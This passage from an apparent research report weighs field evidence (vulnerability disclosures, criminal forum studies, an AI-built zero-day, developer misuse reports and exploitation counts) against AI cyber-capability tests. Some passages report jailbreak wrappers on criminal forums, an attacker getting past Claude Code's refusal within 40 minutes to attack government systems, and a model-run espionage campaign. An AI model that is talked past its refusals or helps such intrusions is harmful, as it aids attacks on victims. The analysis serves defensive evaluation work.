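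The 21 organisations are an imperfect sample of the model's users. They include Adobe, Intel, Oracle and SAP, which Mosk treats as outside Glasswing at the launch, although some could be among the organisations Anthropic did not name. OpenAI also released GPT-5.5 on 23 April and started its own programme for trusted partners on 7 May, so part of May's increase may be due to OpenAI's models.

The credits make the surge even harder to interpret, because extra spending alone can raise the count. If the 21 organisations spent about 3.6 times as much on searching as in 2025 and found flaws at the same cost, their count would rise by 262% without any improvement in the model. The $100 million in credits would pay for 5,000 searches at the price of the OpenBSD search. Epoch AI doesn't know how much the partners spent, so it cannot say how much better the model is at finding flaws on a fixed budget.

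### Partners compared with companies that had no access

Mosk's November study, *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, goes further by adding a comparison group. It follows 13 Glasswing companies (the 12 launch partners, which include Anthropic itself, and IBM, which joined in May) and 267 Chinese companies from October 2025 to September 2026. Anthropic's terms barred the Chinese companies from all its models throughout. Mosk fits the equation

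log(1 + *N*) = company effect + month effect + *β* × access

where *N* is the number of vulnerabilities published in a company's products in a month, and *access* is 1 for a Glasswing company once it has joined and 0 otherwise. The company effect allows for permanent differences in size, and the month effect allows for anything that raised disclosures everywhere. That leaves *β* to measure how much more the Glasswing companies' disclosures grew than the Chinese companies' did.

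Mosk estimates *β* at 0.784. Since e^0.784 is about 2.2, access was associated with an increase of about 120% (95% interval roughly 45% to 230%). The raw averages give a larger effect. The average Glasswing company went from 29 vulnerabilities a month to 116, a fourfold rise, while the Chinese total rose by 23%. That is an increase of about 220% relative to the Chinese total. The main estimate is lower because it gives every company equal weight, whereas Microsoft and Google dominate the raw figures, accounting for about two thirds of the Glasswing vulnerabilities published after May.

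The estimate is valid only if both groups would have grown at the same proportional rate without Glasswing. Mosk finds no significant difference in trend before the partners had access, and no effect in a test that treats the launch as if it had happened a year earlier. There is also no sign that China tightened its disclosure rules. But the two groups differ greatly. Five companies, including the router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK, account for about two thirds of the Chinese vulnerabilities.

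A more serious problem is that the Chinese companies lacked other American models too. When Mosk adds a separate effect for the months since Opus 4.6 came out in February, the estimate for Mythos Preview falls from 120% to about 63%. Mythos Preview may still account for some of the difference, because the partners were using it in March. But GPT-5.5 and two newer versions of Opus came out after the launch, and this check cannot separate their effects from those of Mythos Preview.

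Mosk's second comparison group consists of 26 large non-Chinese companies that could use the same public models as the Glasswing companies. The Glasswing companies' disclosures rose by about 40% relative to this group's, with a 95% interval from a 5% fall to a doubling. This comparison covers only April and May because Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations access to the model on 2 June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The Glasswing companies' lead over the Chinese companies was smaller in those two months than later, so the short window may explain much of the difference between the 40% estimate and the 120% estimate from the comparison with Chinese companies. The 40% could be too low if any of the 26 companies were among the unnamed organisations that had the model from the start.

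### AI-exposed flaws and who found them

Mosk classifies a vulnerability as "AI-exposed" if it is a memory-safety flaw, such as a buffer overflow. A model can easily confirm such a flaw by making the program crash, but it can recognise a missing permission check only if it understands what the program is supposed to do. If Mythos Preview had found only flaws that are easy to confirm, AI-exposed vulnerabilities should have risen most. They rose by about 90% relative to Chinese companies, while other vulnerabilities rose by about 115% and high-impact ones by about 150%.

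The extra flaws were therefore not all easy or trivial. But separating exposed flaws from the others doesn't help show that AI caused the increase, because a general drive to clean up old code would also have raised both counts.

The credits naming who found the bugs are a bigger problem for the study. Outside researchers had no access to Mythos Preview through the vendors' programme, yet their reports to Glasswing companies tripled, from 18 to 54 a month per company. These reports account for about 42% of the total increase, compared with 32% for the companies' own security teams. No source names a finder for the rest. Some of the outside researchers worked for other Glasswing partners, but reports from individuals with no stated employer also tripled. Public models or an influx of new bug hunters must have contributed a good deal to the increase.

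The companies' own finds grew faster, from four a month to 32, and Mosk considers this the most direct evidence that access to the model mattered. But extra spending would also show up first in these numbers, because the credits went to the same teams.

Mosk has no data on that spending. Comparing the partners with other companies removes the effect of causes that affected both groups equally, but only the partners received the model and the credits, so the study measures the effect of joining Project Glasswing as a whole. If the number of flaws found is proportional to spending, a partner could have achieved the 120% increase by spending 2.2 times as much on an older model. If each doubling of spending yields only 30% more flaws, it would have needed to spend about eight times as much. The credits averaged up to $2 million for each of the roughly 50 partners, which could well be eight times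 what some had previously spent on AI searches.

### The argument over hype

In June, Schneier (2026) called the idea that Mythos Preview finds vulnerabilities better than other models "just not true" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details. A reader replied that Schneier could not know the idea was false without those details either.

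Sceptics have a better argument, which holds even if the model is better than its rivals. Nobody has published a test showing that Mythos Preview finds more real vulnerabilities than an older model on the same code for the same money. Outsiders without Mythos Preview also found far more flaws in the partners' software. AISLE reported that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, and curl's lead developer saw no advantage over earlier tools. Anthropic's May progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), concedes that many public models can find large numbers of vulnerabilities, though not the most sophisticated ones. Customers had used one of those models, Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

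An experiment by Carlini and colleagues comes closest to a fair test of discovery. They ran each model once on about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash it could cause. Opus 4.6 caused about 250 to 275 crashes, nearly all in the two mildest grades. Mythos Preview caused more than twice as many, with 595 in those two grades and a handful in more serious ones, and it took full control of the program in ten cases.

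A fixed budget could reverse that result. IAPS estimates that Mythos Preview costs about five times as much to run as Opus 4.6. If both models used the same number of tokens per run, Opus 4.6 caused about twice as many crashes per dollar. That ratio overstates what a large budget would buy with Opus 4.6, because repeated runs on the same code tend to find the same flaws. Opus 4.6 also might never have found some of the serious ones. Still, a company that mainly wanted a long list of bugs might have done just as well with the cheaper model.

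Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who had made an alarmed video about the model, gives the sceptics even odds of being right. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he responds to them with figures from Firefox. Firefox averaged about 25 security fixes a month in 2025 and about 65 a month in February and March 2026, when Mozilla was using Opus 4.6 with a new scaffold. In April, with Mythos Preview, it had 423. Wiblin concludes that the scaffold and the model each made a large difference, though Mozilla also improved its scaffold between the Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview searches.

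Wiblin also argues that the public should care about how capable AI has become, whichever company is ahead. If GPT-5.5 is as good as Mythos Preview, dangerous abilities are spreading faster than Anthropic suggested. That is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks the alarm was unnecessary, but it doesn't help a laboratory find out whether its tests measured a real difference between models. Wiblin withdraws one line from the video, which called the model "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth". Anthropic's evidence never showed that, and the failures it reported on the Linux kernel count against the claim.

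### The claims one by one

| Claim in April 2026 | Verdict from the field |
|---|---|
| The model finds serious unknown flaws in well-tested software | Confirmed |
| It had found thousands of high-severity flaws | Probably true; outside reviewers had confirmed over 1,000 by May |
| These include flaws in every major operating system and browser | Partly confirmed |
| Its severity ratings nearly always match experts' ratings | Contradicted by later reviews |
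| It finds flaws better than all but the most skilled people | Untested |
| It builds exploits far better than earlier models | Barely tested, but well supported by laboratory tests |
| People without security training can use it to build exploits | Untested |

Anthropic reported in May that the model had rated 6,202 of its findings in open-source software as high or critical severity. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and agreed with that rating for 1,094, or 62%. If the same share holds for the rest, nearly 3,900 of the findings are high or critical. The claim about every major operating system and browser is harder to check. There are public examples for FreeBSD, OpenBSD, Linux and Firefox, but Anthropic's evidence for several other systems consisted of hashes and unpublished reports.

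The same reviews undermine the claim about severity. In April, Carlini and colleagues wrote that experts had given the same severity rating as the model in 89% of 198 reports, and were within one level in 98%. By May, of the genuine flaws that the model had rated high or critical, reviewers had lowered 31% to medium or below. The first 198 may have been unusually clear cases. Epoch AI considers better severity ratings one of Mythos Preview's main advantages over earlier models, but the reviews include no figures for an earlier model for comparison.

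No experiment has tested Mythos Preview and expert bug hunters on the same programs for the same amount of time, so its rank among humans is unknown. Mozilla's view that elite researchers could have found all the Firefox bugs is compatible with Anthropic's claim, which excludes the most skilled people.

Exploit development has had little testing in the field because the model's users were defenders, who publish fixes but seldom exploits. Some partners reported that the model combined minor bugs into serious attacks. The best public case is the FreeBSD flaw, for which Mythos Preview built a complete exploit without help. According to Carlini and colleagues, an outside company got Opus 4.6 to exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance. This compares the two models directly, but on only one flaw, and nobody has said how many attempts either needed.

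Attack records don't test the claim either, because attackers did not have the model. Attackers had earlier exploited 1.4% of Glasswing vulnerabilities within a month of publication, and this share fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese companies. The number exploited did not change significantly relative to the large non-Chinese companies, although Mosk's data are too sparse to rule out a moderate change. The share probably fell because the partners published many more flaws that attackers were not using.

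The claim about untrained users matters most for capability thresholds about helping people with little expertise, and it has the least evidence behind it. Anthropic's engineers may have had no formal security training, but they write software for a living and work with the people who built the model. Neither the outside tests nor the partners' reports show what a beginner could do with the model.

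## Criminal forums and attacks in the wild

Many capability thresholds concern criminals with little expertise, and some of those criminals discuss AI on cybercrime forums. Their advertisements, tutorials, complaints and boasts stay online for years, so researchers can search them. A single post is weak evidence because its author is anonymous and may be lying, but thousands of posts together give a better idea of what criminals ask for, buy and give up on.

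### Two studies of forum posts

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, used CrimeBB, the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive of more than 100 million posts. They searched it for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "prompt", and kept 97,895 threads started between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025. They read 3,203 of these closely: 300 drawn at random across forums and dates, another 300 drawn across topics, and 2,603 that a small language model had classified as being about coding or hacking with AI.

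The threads the model picked were long and detailed, and would have misled the team if they had read nothing else. The other 600 threads contained more common uses of AI that never appeared in the model's selection. Anyone who collects forum posts by searching for AI hacking can easily overestimate how much of it there is.

Hughes and colleagues found that forum users were very interested in AI but had little success using it for hacking. They used it mainly for spam websites, fake social media accounts, romance scams and other schemes that earn a little money from each of many victims or page views. People who could already program saved time on ordinary coding. Beginners got little from the models and did better with the ready-made scripts that forums have long shared. The team saw no credible account of anyone using a model to find a new vulnerability.

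They later added threads up to 10 July 2026 and read 575 of them. From January, coding with Claude was normal on the forums, as it was in legitimate companies, but newcomers still complained that they could not get anything useful from it. Other members announced programs they had finished with AI, then complained that they could not make money from those programs.

Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, studied a more exclusive part of the market. They searched the collection of Flare Systems, a threat intelligence company where Paquette works, and found 12,707 threads from January to July 2025. They kept 163 threads from 21 forums, some of which, such as Exploit.in and XSS, admit only people whom members have invited or vetted. They rated about a third of the threads as technically advanced. Even so, they concluded that criminals were still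 experimenting with AI, and that it looked more promising for scams than for writing malware.

The two studies agree even though they cover different kinds of forum, which makes their shared conclusion about 2025 more convincing. The evidence for 2026 is thinner, because only Hughes and colleagues have data from that year and their forums are open to anyone. The University of Edinburgh announced the results from the Cambridge data under the headline *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, which is therefore too broad. Neither study covers vetted criminals with 2026 models, the group that a laboratory would most like to know about.

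### The trade in criminal chatbots

In 50 threads, Dupont and colleagues counted 27 AI products made for criminals. WormGPT came up in 13 threads and FraudGPT in nine, while 21 of the products appeared only once or twice. According to Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*, many were wrappers, in which the seller passed the customer's questions to a mainstream model along with a prompt meant to defeat its safeguards.

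Sellers have reasons to exaggerate. Buyers can't see which model a product uses, and an anonymous seller can disappear when customers complain. News reports about dangerous criminal AI provide free advertising. The sellers of one widely reported chatbot eventually admitted on a forum that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". They had built it on GPT-J 6B, a small free model, and said that anyone could get the same results or better by jailbreaking ChatGPT. Hughes and colleagues found many requests for free access to such tools but no significant evidence that anyone had used them successfully.

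Legitimate businesses exaggerate too. Dupont and colleagues mention a report from MIT's Sloan School of Management that put the share of ransomware using AI at 80%, a figure security professionals quickly debunked.

Some criminals have used these products to write real malware. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that two ransomware programs, FunkLocker and RALord, share encryption errors peculiar to code that WormGPT produces. This is better evidence than an advertisement or a complaint, because it comes from the malware itself. The errors also suggest that WormGPT was bad at writing ransomware. But a laboratory can learn almost nothing from this evidence about its newest model, because these products resell old models or ones that the laboratory has already tested.

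### Why skilled groups stay silent

A criminal with an exploit for an unknown flaw risks losing money by talking about it, because the vendor may hear and fix the flaw. Talking also attracts competitors and the police. Members of the forums that Dupont and colleagues studied warn one another that AI companies monitor conversations and cooperate with law enforcement. In a thread about fake online models, one user in the Cambridge data said that the few people who succeed never want attention.

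Hughes and colleagues accept that some criminals may keep their successes to themselves, but argue that silence is still informative because when earlier tools worked, people soon began to sell adaptations, tutorials and technical help. They found no such market for AI in ransomware, botnet management or the rental of attacks that flood websites with traffic.

That argument is good for tools that keep their value when many people use them, but much weaker for unknown flaws, which lose their value once many buyers have them. The silence therefore suggests that AI had not transformed routine cybercrime by mid-2026, but it is weak evidence about whether a skilled group had used AI to find a flaw.

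Leaks give a more candid view of skilled groups, because members were not writing for customers or rivals. CSIS notes that in leaked chats from the ransomware group Black Basta, members routinely discussed using ChatGPT to draft phishing messages. This is one group and a modest use of AI, but it fits the finding that AI has helped more with deception than with hacking.

Doubts about AI can be as self-interested as boasts. One malware writer told a forum that good malware still needs advanced knowledge, then added, "I am probably trying to protect my job out here". A seller advertised a program by pointing out that AI had not written it. Some contributors are undercover analysts, who have to post regularly to be believed.

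Forum data may soon become less reliable. Dupont and colleagues suggest that the police flood criminal markets with fake AI products and plant stories about AI getting criminals caught. If the police do this, some of the doubts and disappointed customers that researchers later count will be the result of police operations.

### What a forum claim would need

A tutorial from early 2025 in the Cambridge data is almost testable. Its author describes how to disguise malware from Windows Defender, Microsoft's antivirus program, using the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. The author asks the model for a new encryption method and adds it to a free disguising tool that Defender already recognises. The post includes the model, the prompt and the target. But the author claims only that the result "should" get past Defender, and tells readers to rename variables and restructure the code by hand for a better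 disguise. Another member replied that defending against such work would be easy.

Suppose a laboratory had concluded that R1 could not help malware evade an up-to-date Defender. To challenge that conclusion with the tutorial, a researcher would have to build three versions of the tool: one with only the model's encryption, one with only the manual changes, and one with both. If only the versions with the model's encryption got past Defender, that encryption was responsible. The researcher would also need to repeat the prompt, say 20 times, to check whether the first success was luck.

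A criminal who claims to have used a model to find an unknown flaw would need to show that the flaw was unknown at the time and share logs of the session. Criminals seldom have a reason to share their logs, so a forum claim is usually more useful as a lead than as evidence.

### A zero-day exploit built with AI

Five months after the main Cambridge sample ended, Google reported a case of the kind that the sample lacked. The *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 11 May, describes a zero-day exploit (one for a flaw that the vendor has not yet patched) that well-known criminal groups were planning to use in a mass attack. The exploit was a Python script that bypassed two-factor authentication, the extra code that many services require after a password. It targeted a popular open-source tool that administrators use to manage computers through a web browser.

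Google has "high confidence" that the criminals used an AI model both to find the flaw and to build the exploit. It points to the way the script was written:

- The code contained many explanatory notes of the kind that a teacher would write for students.
- It included a severity score that was made up.
- It had detailed help menus, a neatly defined set of text colours and a tidy textbook layout.

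The invented score is perhaps the best of these signs. Nobody had published the flaw, so it had no official score, and a criminal has little reason to rate the severity of a private exploit. But models often imitate published security notices, which include a score.

These signs are good evidence that AI wrote the script but much weaker evidence that AI found the flaw. Suppose that criminals write half of their exploit scripts with AI, and that these signs appear in 80% of those scripts but only 2% of the ones people write themselves. A script with these signs then has about a 98% chance of being AI-written. But if 60% of the criminals who write scripts with AI found the flaw themselves or bought it, the chance that AI found it is only about 39%.

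Google also cites the type of flaw as evidence that AI discovered it. The programmer had written an exception into the login code that contradicted the rule requiring a second factor. Conventional tools tend to miss such contradictions because they search for crashes and dangerous inputs, whereas a language model can read the code and work out what the programmer intended. This makes AI discovery more plausible, but people also find logic errors by reading code. Google may have other, unpublished evidence.

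The method can also miss cases, because an attacker can delete the notes and the invented score in seconds. Analysts who rely on style will therefore catch mainly careless criminals. CSIS adds that AI makes different authors' code look alike, so it is harder to tell who is behind an attack.

Press coverage made the case sound more certain and more dangerous than Google did. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) calls it the first confirmed case, but Google wrote that it "believes" AI was involved. The exploit works only for someone who already has a valid username and password. SiliconANGLE also reports that errors in the criminals' set-up probably interfered with its use, and Google says its discovery of the exploit may have prevented the attack.

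If Google is right about the discovery, at least one model available to criminals can help them find and exploit an unknown flaw. The case is not evidence against any particular model's test results, because Google does not name the model and says only that it was probably not Gemini. But it points to a gap in the tests. CyberGym, for example, covers only memory errors, so a model could score badly on it and still be good at finding contradictions in login code.

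### Misuse reports from AI developers

AI developers can see more than outside investigators when an attacker uses their product. They have the prompts, the exact version of the model and its safeguard settings, and they can count failed attempts. Their misuse reports could therefore give the total number of attempts, which other field reports lack.

The published reports mostly describe what attackers tried. One group told Gemini that it was a security expert examining a router's software. Google observed another, the North Korean group APT45, sending thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and check exploits for them. Google concludes that APT45 built a larger collection of exploits than it could have without AI, but does not say how many worked. With that number and the number of prompts, a laboratory could have compared the group's success rate with its own test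 scores.

A developer also sees only its own customers. It cannot observe a criminal who runs an open model on a private machine, and it may see a customer's commands without learning whether the attack succeeded. It also has mixed motives for reporting an attacker it catches, because it can advertise its vigilance and the power of its model but must also admit that the product helped a criminal.

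Descriptions of the threat vary even within one company. In November 2025, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* announced "a new operational phase of AI abuse", in which attackers were using malware that queries a model while it runs. Six months later, Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, said that such malware was "mostly experimental", according to Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI*. The security company CrowdStrike similarly judged that LAMEHUG, a Russian example, was not meaningfully more effective or sophisticated than ordinary malware.

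The best-known misuse report, published by Anthropic in November 2025, covers the largely automated espionage campaign described earlier. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude for everything from exploring networks to extracting data. Anthropic also reported that Claude's hallucinations made the attackers less effective.

Critics complained that Anthropic had published too little technical evidence for outsiders to check its account. Defenders usually share the network addresses and file fingerprints from an attack so that others can look for them. Those details would have helped other companies confirm that the attack happened, but they would not have shown how much of the work Claude did. Outsiders would need the session logs, with the victims' names removed, to check that.

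Hughes and colleagues point out that the attackers used Claude to run common open-source hacking tools on a larger scale, not to invent new methods. They also cite a rebuttal that suggests a high failure rate. The case is therefore compatible with a low score on an exploit-building test such as ExploitGym. It is more relevant to simulated networks such as The Last Ones, where a model has to choose tools, use what it finds and continue for many steps.

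CSIS considers a breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026 more typical. One skilled person directed every stage of the attack, using Claude Code and ChatGPT to explore hundreds of servers and refine exploits. Claude Code refused to help at first, but within 40 minutes the attacker had bypassed the refusal and was attacking live systems. A laboratory that tested the model with its safeguards on and recorded only refusals would have badly underestimated what this attacker could do with it.

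CSIS believes the attacker achieved far more than they could have without AI. That is plausible, but nobody knows what the same person would have managed without it. CrowdStrike expects moderately skilled groups to gain the most, because they can recognise a model's mistakes but have lacked the staff to work quickly. The forum studies also suggest that some skill is necessary, so thresholds that mention only beginners may leave out the criminals who benefit most.

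### How many flaws attackers exploit

Counts of exploited flaws cover many more attacks than case reports do. VulnCheck's list of known exploited vulnerabilities grew by 495 in the first half of 2026. The table shows the time between a CVE's publication and the first evidence of an attack.

| Time from publication to evidence of attack | Vulnerabilities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 116 | 23% |
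| 1 to 31 days | 75 | 15% |
| 32 days to 1 year | 156 | 32% |
| 1 to 2 years | 56 | 11% |
| 2 to 4 years | 37 | 7% |
| More than 4 years | 55 | 11% |

The median time fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days, but this is weak evidence that AI has made attackers faster. The share of flaws attacked by the day of publication also fell, from 29% to 23%, and about 200 flaws came under attack within 31 days, roughly the same as in 2024 and 2025. Attackers were therefore no more likely to attack a new flaw quickly, and the drop in the median must come from flaws first attacked more than a month after publication. The figures are also based on when somebody noticed an attack, so better monitoring would shorten the median even if attackers kept the same pace.

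The number of exploited flaws rose 10% from the previous six months, while published CVEs rose 45%. As a result, there were 1.4 newly exploited flaws for every 100 new CVEs, compared with 2.7 in the second half of 2023. VulnCheck cautions that attacks often come months or years after publication, so more of the new flaws may still be exploited.

Google's count rose much more steeply. Mascellino reports that the average number of exploited flaws went from 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 a month in the first eight months of 2026. Zero-days rose only from 8 to 11 a month, and 22 of them came in August alone. Without August, the average would have been about 9. Most of the growth came from n-days, which are flaws that attackers use after the details are public. These rose from about 2.5 to 7 a month.

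Google suggests that AI may be helping attackers turn patches into exploits. That is a natural use for a model, and many laboratory tests include the same kind of task. But the counts don't record whether any attacker used AI.

VulnCheck's total averages more than 80 flaws a month, over four times Google's. VulnCheck draws on many sources, 79 of which were each the first to report at least one attack, and a third of the flaws it lists are in website software such as WordPress add-ons. A laboratory comparing attacks with its test scores would find that attacks rose by 10% or 70%, depending on the list and period it chose.

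### Attacks on flaws that AI found

Attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 AI-found flaws on VulnCheck's list, or 1.3%, with a 95% interval of about 0.8 to 2.2%. VulnCheck notes that this is close to the 1.4% for all vulnerabilities, and sees no sign that flaws found by AI are more likely to be attacked.

However, the two percentages measure different things. The 1.4% compares all flaws newly seen in attacks, however old, with the CVEs published in the same six months. The 1.3% is the share of a fixed group of AI-found flaws that attackers had used so far. Of the roughly 35,000 CVEs published in those months, about 200 were attacked within 31 days. That rate of about 0.6% is the nearest equivalent to the 1.3%, and is less than half as high.

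This comparison isn't fair either, because some of the AI finds dated from 2025, which gave attackers longer to use them. But CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) points out that Project Glasswing began only in April, and similar programmes at Microsoft and OpenAI in May, so many other AI finds were only weeks old. A fair comparison would follow both groups for the same number of days after publication. Until somebody makes one, it remains possible that AI finds are more dangerous than average, perhaps because researchers point their agents at important software.

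Even a fair comparison would not measure how much attackers use AI. Hacktron AI, an autonomous system, found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote access software (CVE-2026-1731). One group of attackers used it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups followed within a week. This counts as an attack on an AI-found flaw, although all the attackers may have worked without AI. If criminals find a flaw with AI and a defender discovers their attack, the CVE record is likely to credit the defender. The flaw would then be missing from the list of AI finds, even though this kind of case matters most for judging what attackers can do with a model.

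Counts of attacks by groups known to use AI have a different problem because they may include attacks in which AI made no difference. CSIS quotes CrowdStrike's figure that attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" rose by 89% from 2024 to 2025, but most of the attacks used existing methods. If a busy group begins to write its emails with a chatbot, all its attacks may enter this count.

A better measure would come from a random sample of intrusions. Investigators would search each victim's systems, and any attackers' machines police had seized, for traces of model use. AI developers would check their own logs for the same attacks. This would still miss attackers who leave no traces, but the number of intrusions examined would be known, so investigators could calculate the share with evidence of model use.

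### The rise in autumn 2026

The forum studies and VulnCheck's counts all end by July 2026, and reports from the following months describe a worse situation. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial models. The NCSC found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but were not new kinds of attack. It said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

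Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble*. At that pace, the month's total would be more than eight times the spring level. On 5 December, the FBI warned that attackers using AI had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, as Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*.

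Google had reached a similar conclusion by mid-November. Its *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) describes attackers as shifting to autonomous attacks, although the page also promotes Google's product for stopping them. CSIS had still called such attacks "largely aspirational" after the announcement of Mythos Preview in April.

The Japanese figures are the only ones here that quantify the rise, and they count reports of breaches, not attacks. An attack on one company that stores data for hundreds of others could produce hundreds of reports. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but a surge of this size could also have other causes. Reports of trouble from three national authorities on three continents within the same few months are harder to dismiss, although the authorities may have influenced one another.

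The NCSC's description of the methods is the most useful detail for laboratories. If the attacks used familiar methods but were cheaper and more persistent, they are some evidence that models can carry out long sequences of ordinary hacking steps, which simulated networks are meant to test. They provide little evidence about whether models can build new exploits for hardened software. They also involved cheap open models, so a laboratory can't treat them as a field test of its most advanced model.

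### Does the absence of a catastrophe prove anything?

Anthropic's announcement in April led to predictions of disaster, but eight months later AI has not caused a catastrophic cyberattack. This is strong evidence that the evaluations overstated the danger only if a catastrophe would have been likely had they been right.

Suppose someone thinks the evaluations were equally likely to be right or overstated, and puts the chance of a catastrophe within eight months at 10% if they were right and 2% if they were overstated. After eight months without a catastrophe, the probability that the evaluations were right falls only from 50% to 48%. It would fall to 9% if the person had thought a catastrophe 90% likely given that the evaluations were right. People who treat the absence of a catastrophe as strong evidence that the evaluations were overstated are therefore assuming that capable models would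 very probably have led to one within eight months.

Restricted access is one reason to doubt that assumption. Criminals did not have Mythos Preview, so they could hardly have caused a disaster with it. But this does not explain the lack of a disaster involving models that anyone could buy, such as GPT-5.5. Criminals also get around subscription restrictions. In June 2025, a seller on Exploit.in offered accounts with Google's most expensive AI subscription, which cost $250 a month, for $80 each. Safeguards still slow such users down, and members of open forums complain that jailbreaks often stop working within days.

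Delay is a better explanation for models on general sale. Nearly a third of the flaws that VulnCheck added in the first half of 2026 were more than a year old before anyone saw an attack on them. Criminals also need time to fit a new tool into a business that already makes money, and many early attempts fail. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem for governments an "evidence dilemma", because models improve quickly while evidence of their risks appears slowly. Anyone who drew a final conclusion from VulnCheck's figures in July would have missed what happened in the autumn.

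Some kinds of harm can go undetected. VulnCheck keeps vulnerable machines online as bait and saw attackers use 61 of the 495 flaws against them. Only 12 of those 61 were on the official list kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Google also warns in its review of 2025 that its zero-day counts may be incomplete and may change as past incidents come to light. Spies especially try to stay hidden, so a large theft of secrets could already have happened. But people would notice a long power cut or the collapse of a payment system, so undetected attacks can't explain why a prediction of that kind of disaster failed.

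Attackers may also have little use for the abilities that tests measure. CSIS reports that 82% of the intrusions detected in 2025 involved no malware, and many attackers logged in with stolen passwords. A model that excels at building browser exploits could change few attacks as long as stealing passwords is easier.

If a laboratory had predicted that attackers would exploit twice as many browser flaws within a year of a model's public release, a year without any increase would be strong evidence against that prediction. An ExploitBench score is not a forecast of how much harm will occur by a given date, so the calm of the past eight months can't show that the score was too high.

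## How AI laboratories have used field evidence

AI developers can see some field evidence that outsiders can't, such as the prompts of customers who try to misuse their models. They use field evidence to choose test tasks, support claims about new models and set safeguards. None of these uses checks whether a test score was right, which requires comparing the score with what people later achieved.

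### Choosing what to test

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) describes step by step how Google DeepMind built a test from records of real attacks. The team began with a Google Threat Intelligence Group catalogue of more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, in over 20 countries. People had asked for help with researching known flaws, writing more persuasive scam emails and adding encryption to malware. The team also used a database of major cyberattacks and breach investigations by Mandiant, Google's security firm.

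The team used these records to choose seven types of attack that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI: phishing, malware, denial of service (flooding a service with traffic), man-in-the-middle attacks (intercepting other people's communications), SQL injection (inserting database commands into a website's input fields), zero-day attacks and cross-site scripting.

To estimate where attackers spend their effort, ten security experts at Google then studied 13 damaging attacks from 2010 onwards, including the WannaCry ransomware outbreak and the SolarWinds espionage campaign. For each phase of an attack, they estimated how many days and how much money a typical Google security expert would need to repeat it without AI. They converted the days to dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year, and called a phase a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10% of the total cost.

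| Phase of the attack | Attacks where it was a bottleneck | Average share of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation (preparing malware or exploits) | 9 of 13 | 36% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% |
| Final actions, such as stealing data | 5 | 18% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6% |
| Installation | 2 | 3% |

These figures are a good reason to test other skills as well as exploit building. If AI made weaponisation free, an attack with this average cost breakdown would still cost 64% as much as before. To halve the cost, AI would have to remove nearly all the work of both weaponisation and reconnaissance.

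Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, now long obsolete, on 50 unpublished challenges from Pattern Labs, an outside tester that later worked on GPT-5. The model could run up to 30 commands on each challenge. It solved 11 of the 50, including four of the 28 medium challenges and one of the 12 hard ones. Its success rate was 40% on avoiding detection and attribution, 30% on writing malware, 11% on gathering information and 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities. The researchers concluded that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities, and that most cyber tests neglect evasion.

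The field records show what attackers tried to do with AI and which phases cost the most, which justifies the choice of skills to test. The records don't validate the scores, so a model that solves 40% of evasion challenges might still not help a real intruder stay hidden. The challenges came from an existing library and may only loosely resemble the bottlenecks in the 13 attacks. Rodriguez and colleagues had planned to measure how much a model reduces an attacker's costs, but they reported success rates and a chart of potential savings inferred from those rates.

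The cap of 30 commands probably also lowered the scores, because Gemini often wasted commands by getting their options wrong or by repeatedly trying slight variations of a failed idea.

Google could use the same records to check the challenge scores if it learned how many of the attempts worked. If attackers got useful help from Gemini with evasion far more often than with exploitation, that would match the pattern in the scores. A similar match for the next two or three models would be evidence that the challenges help predict where models give attackers useful help. Google would first have to find out what happened after each conversation, which a developer often can't see.

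Tests based on past attacks can also miss what is new about AI. The Frontier Model Forum says developers pick their worst-case scenarios partly from historical disasters such as NotPetya and the Morris worm. Anthropic matched 13,873 observations of malicious activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques, and found a category for every one. But the catalogue had no entry for a model that runs a whole attack and changes its plans without human help, the ability that set the most dangerous attackers apart. A laboratory that took its tasks from the catalogue might test every step of an attack without testing whether the model can link them.

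### When the standard tests ran out

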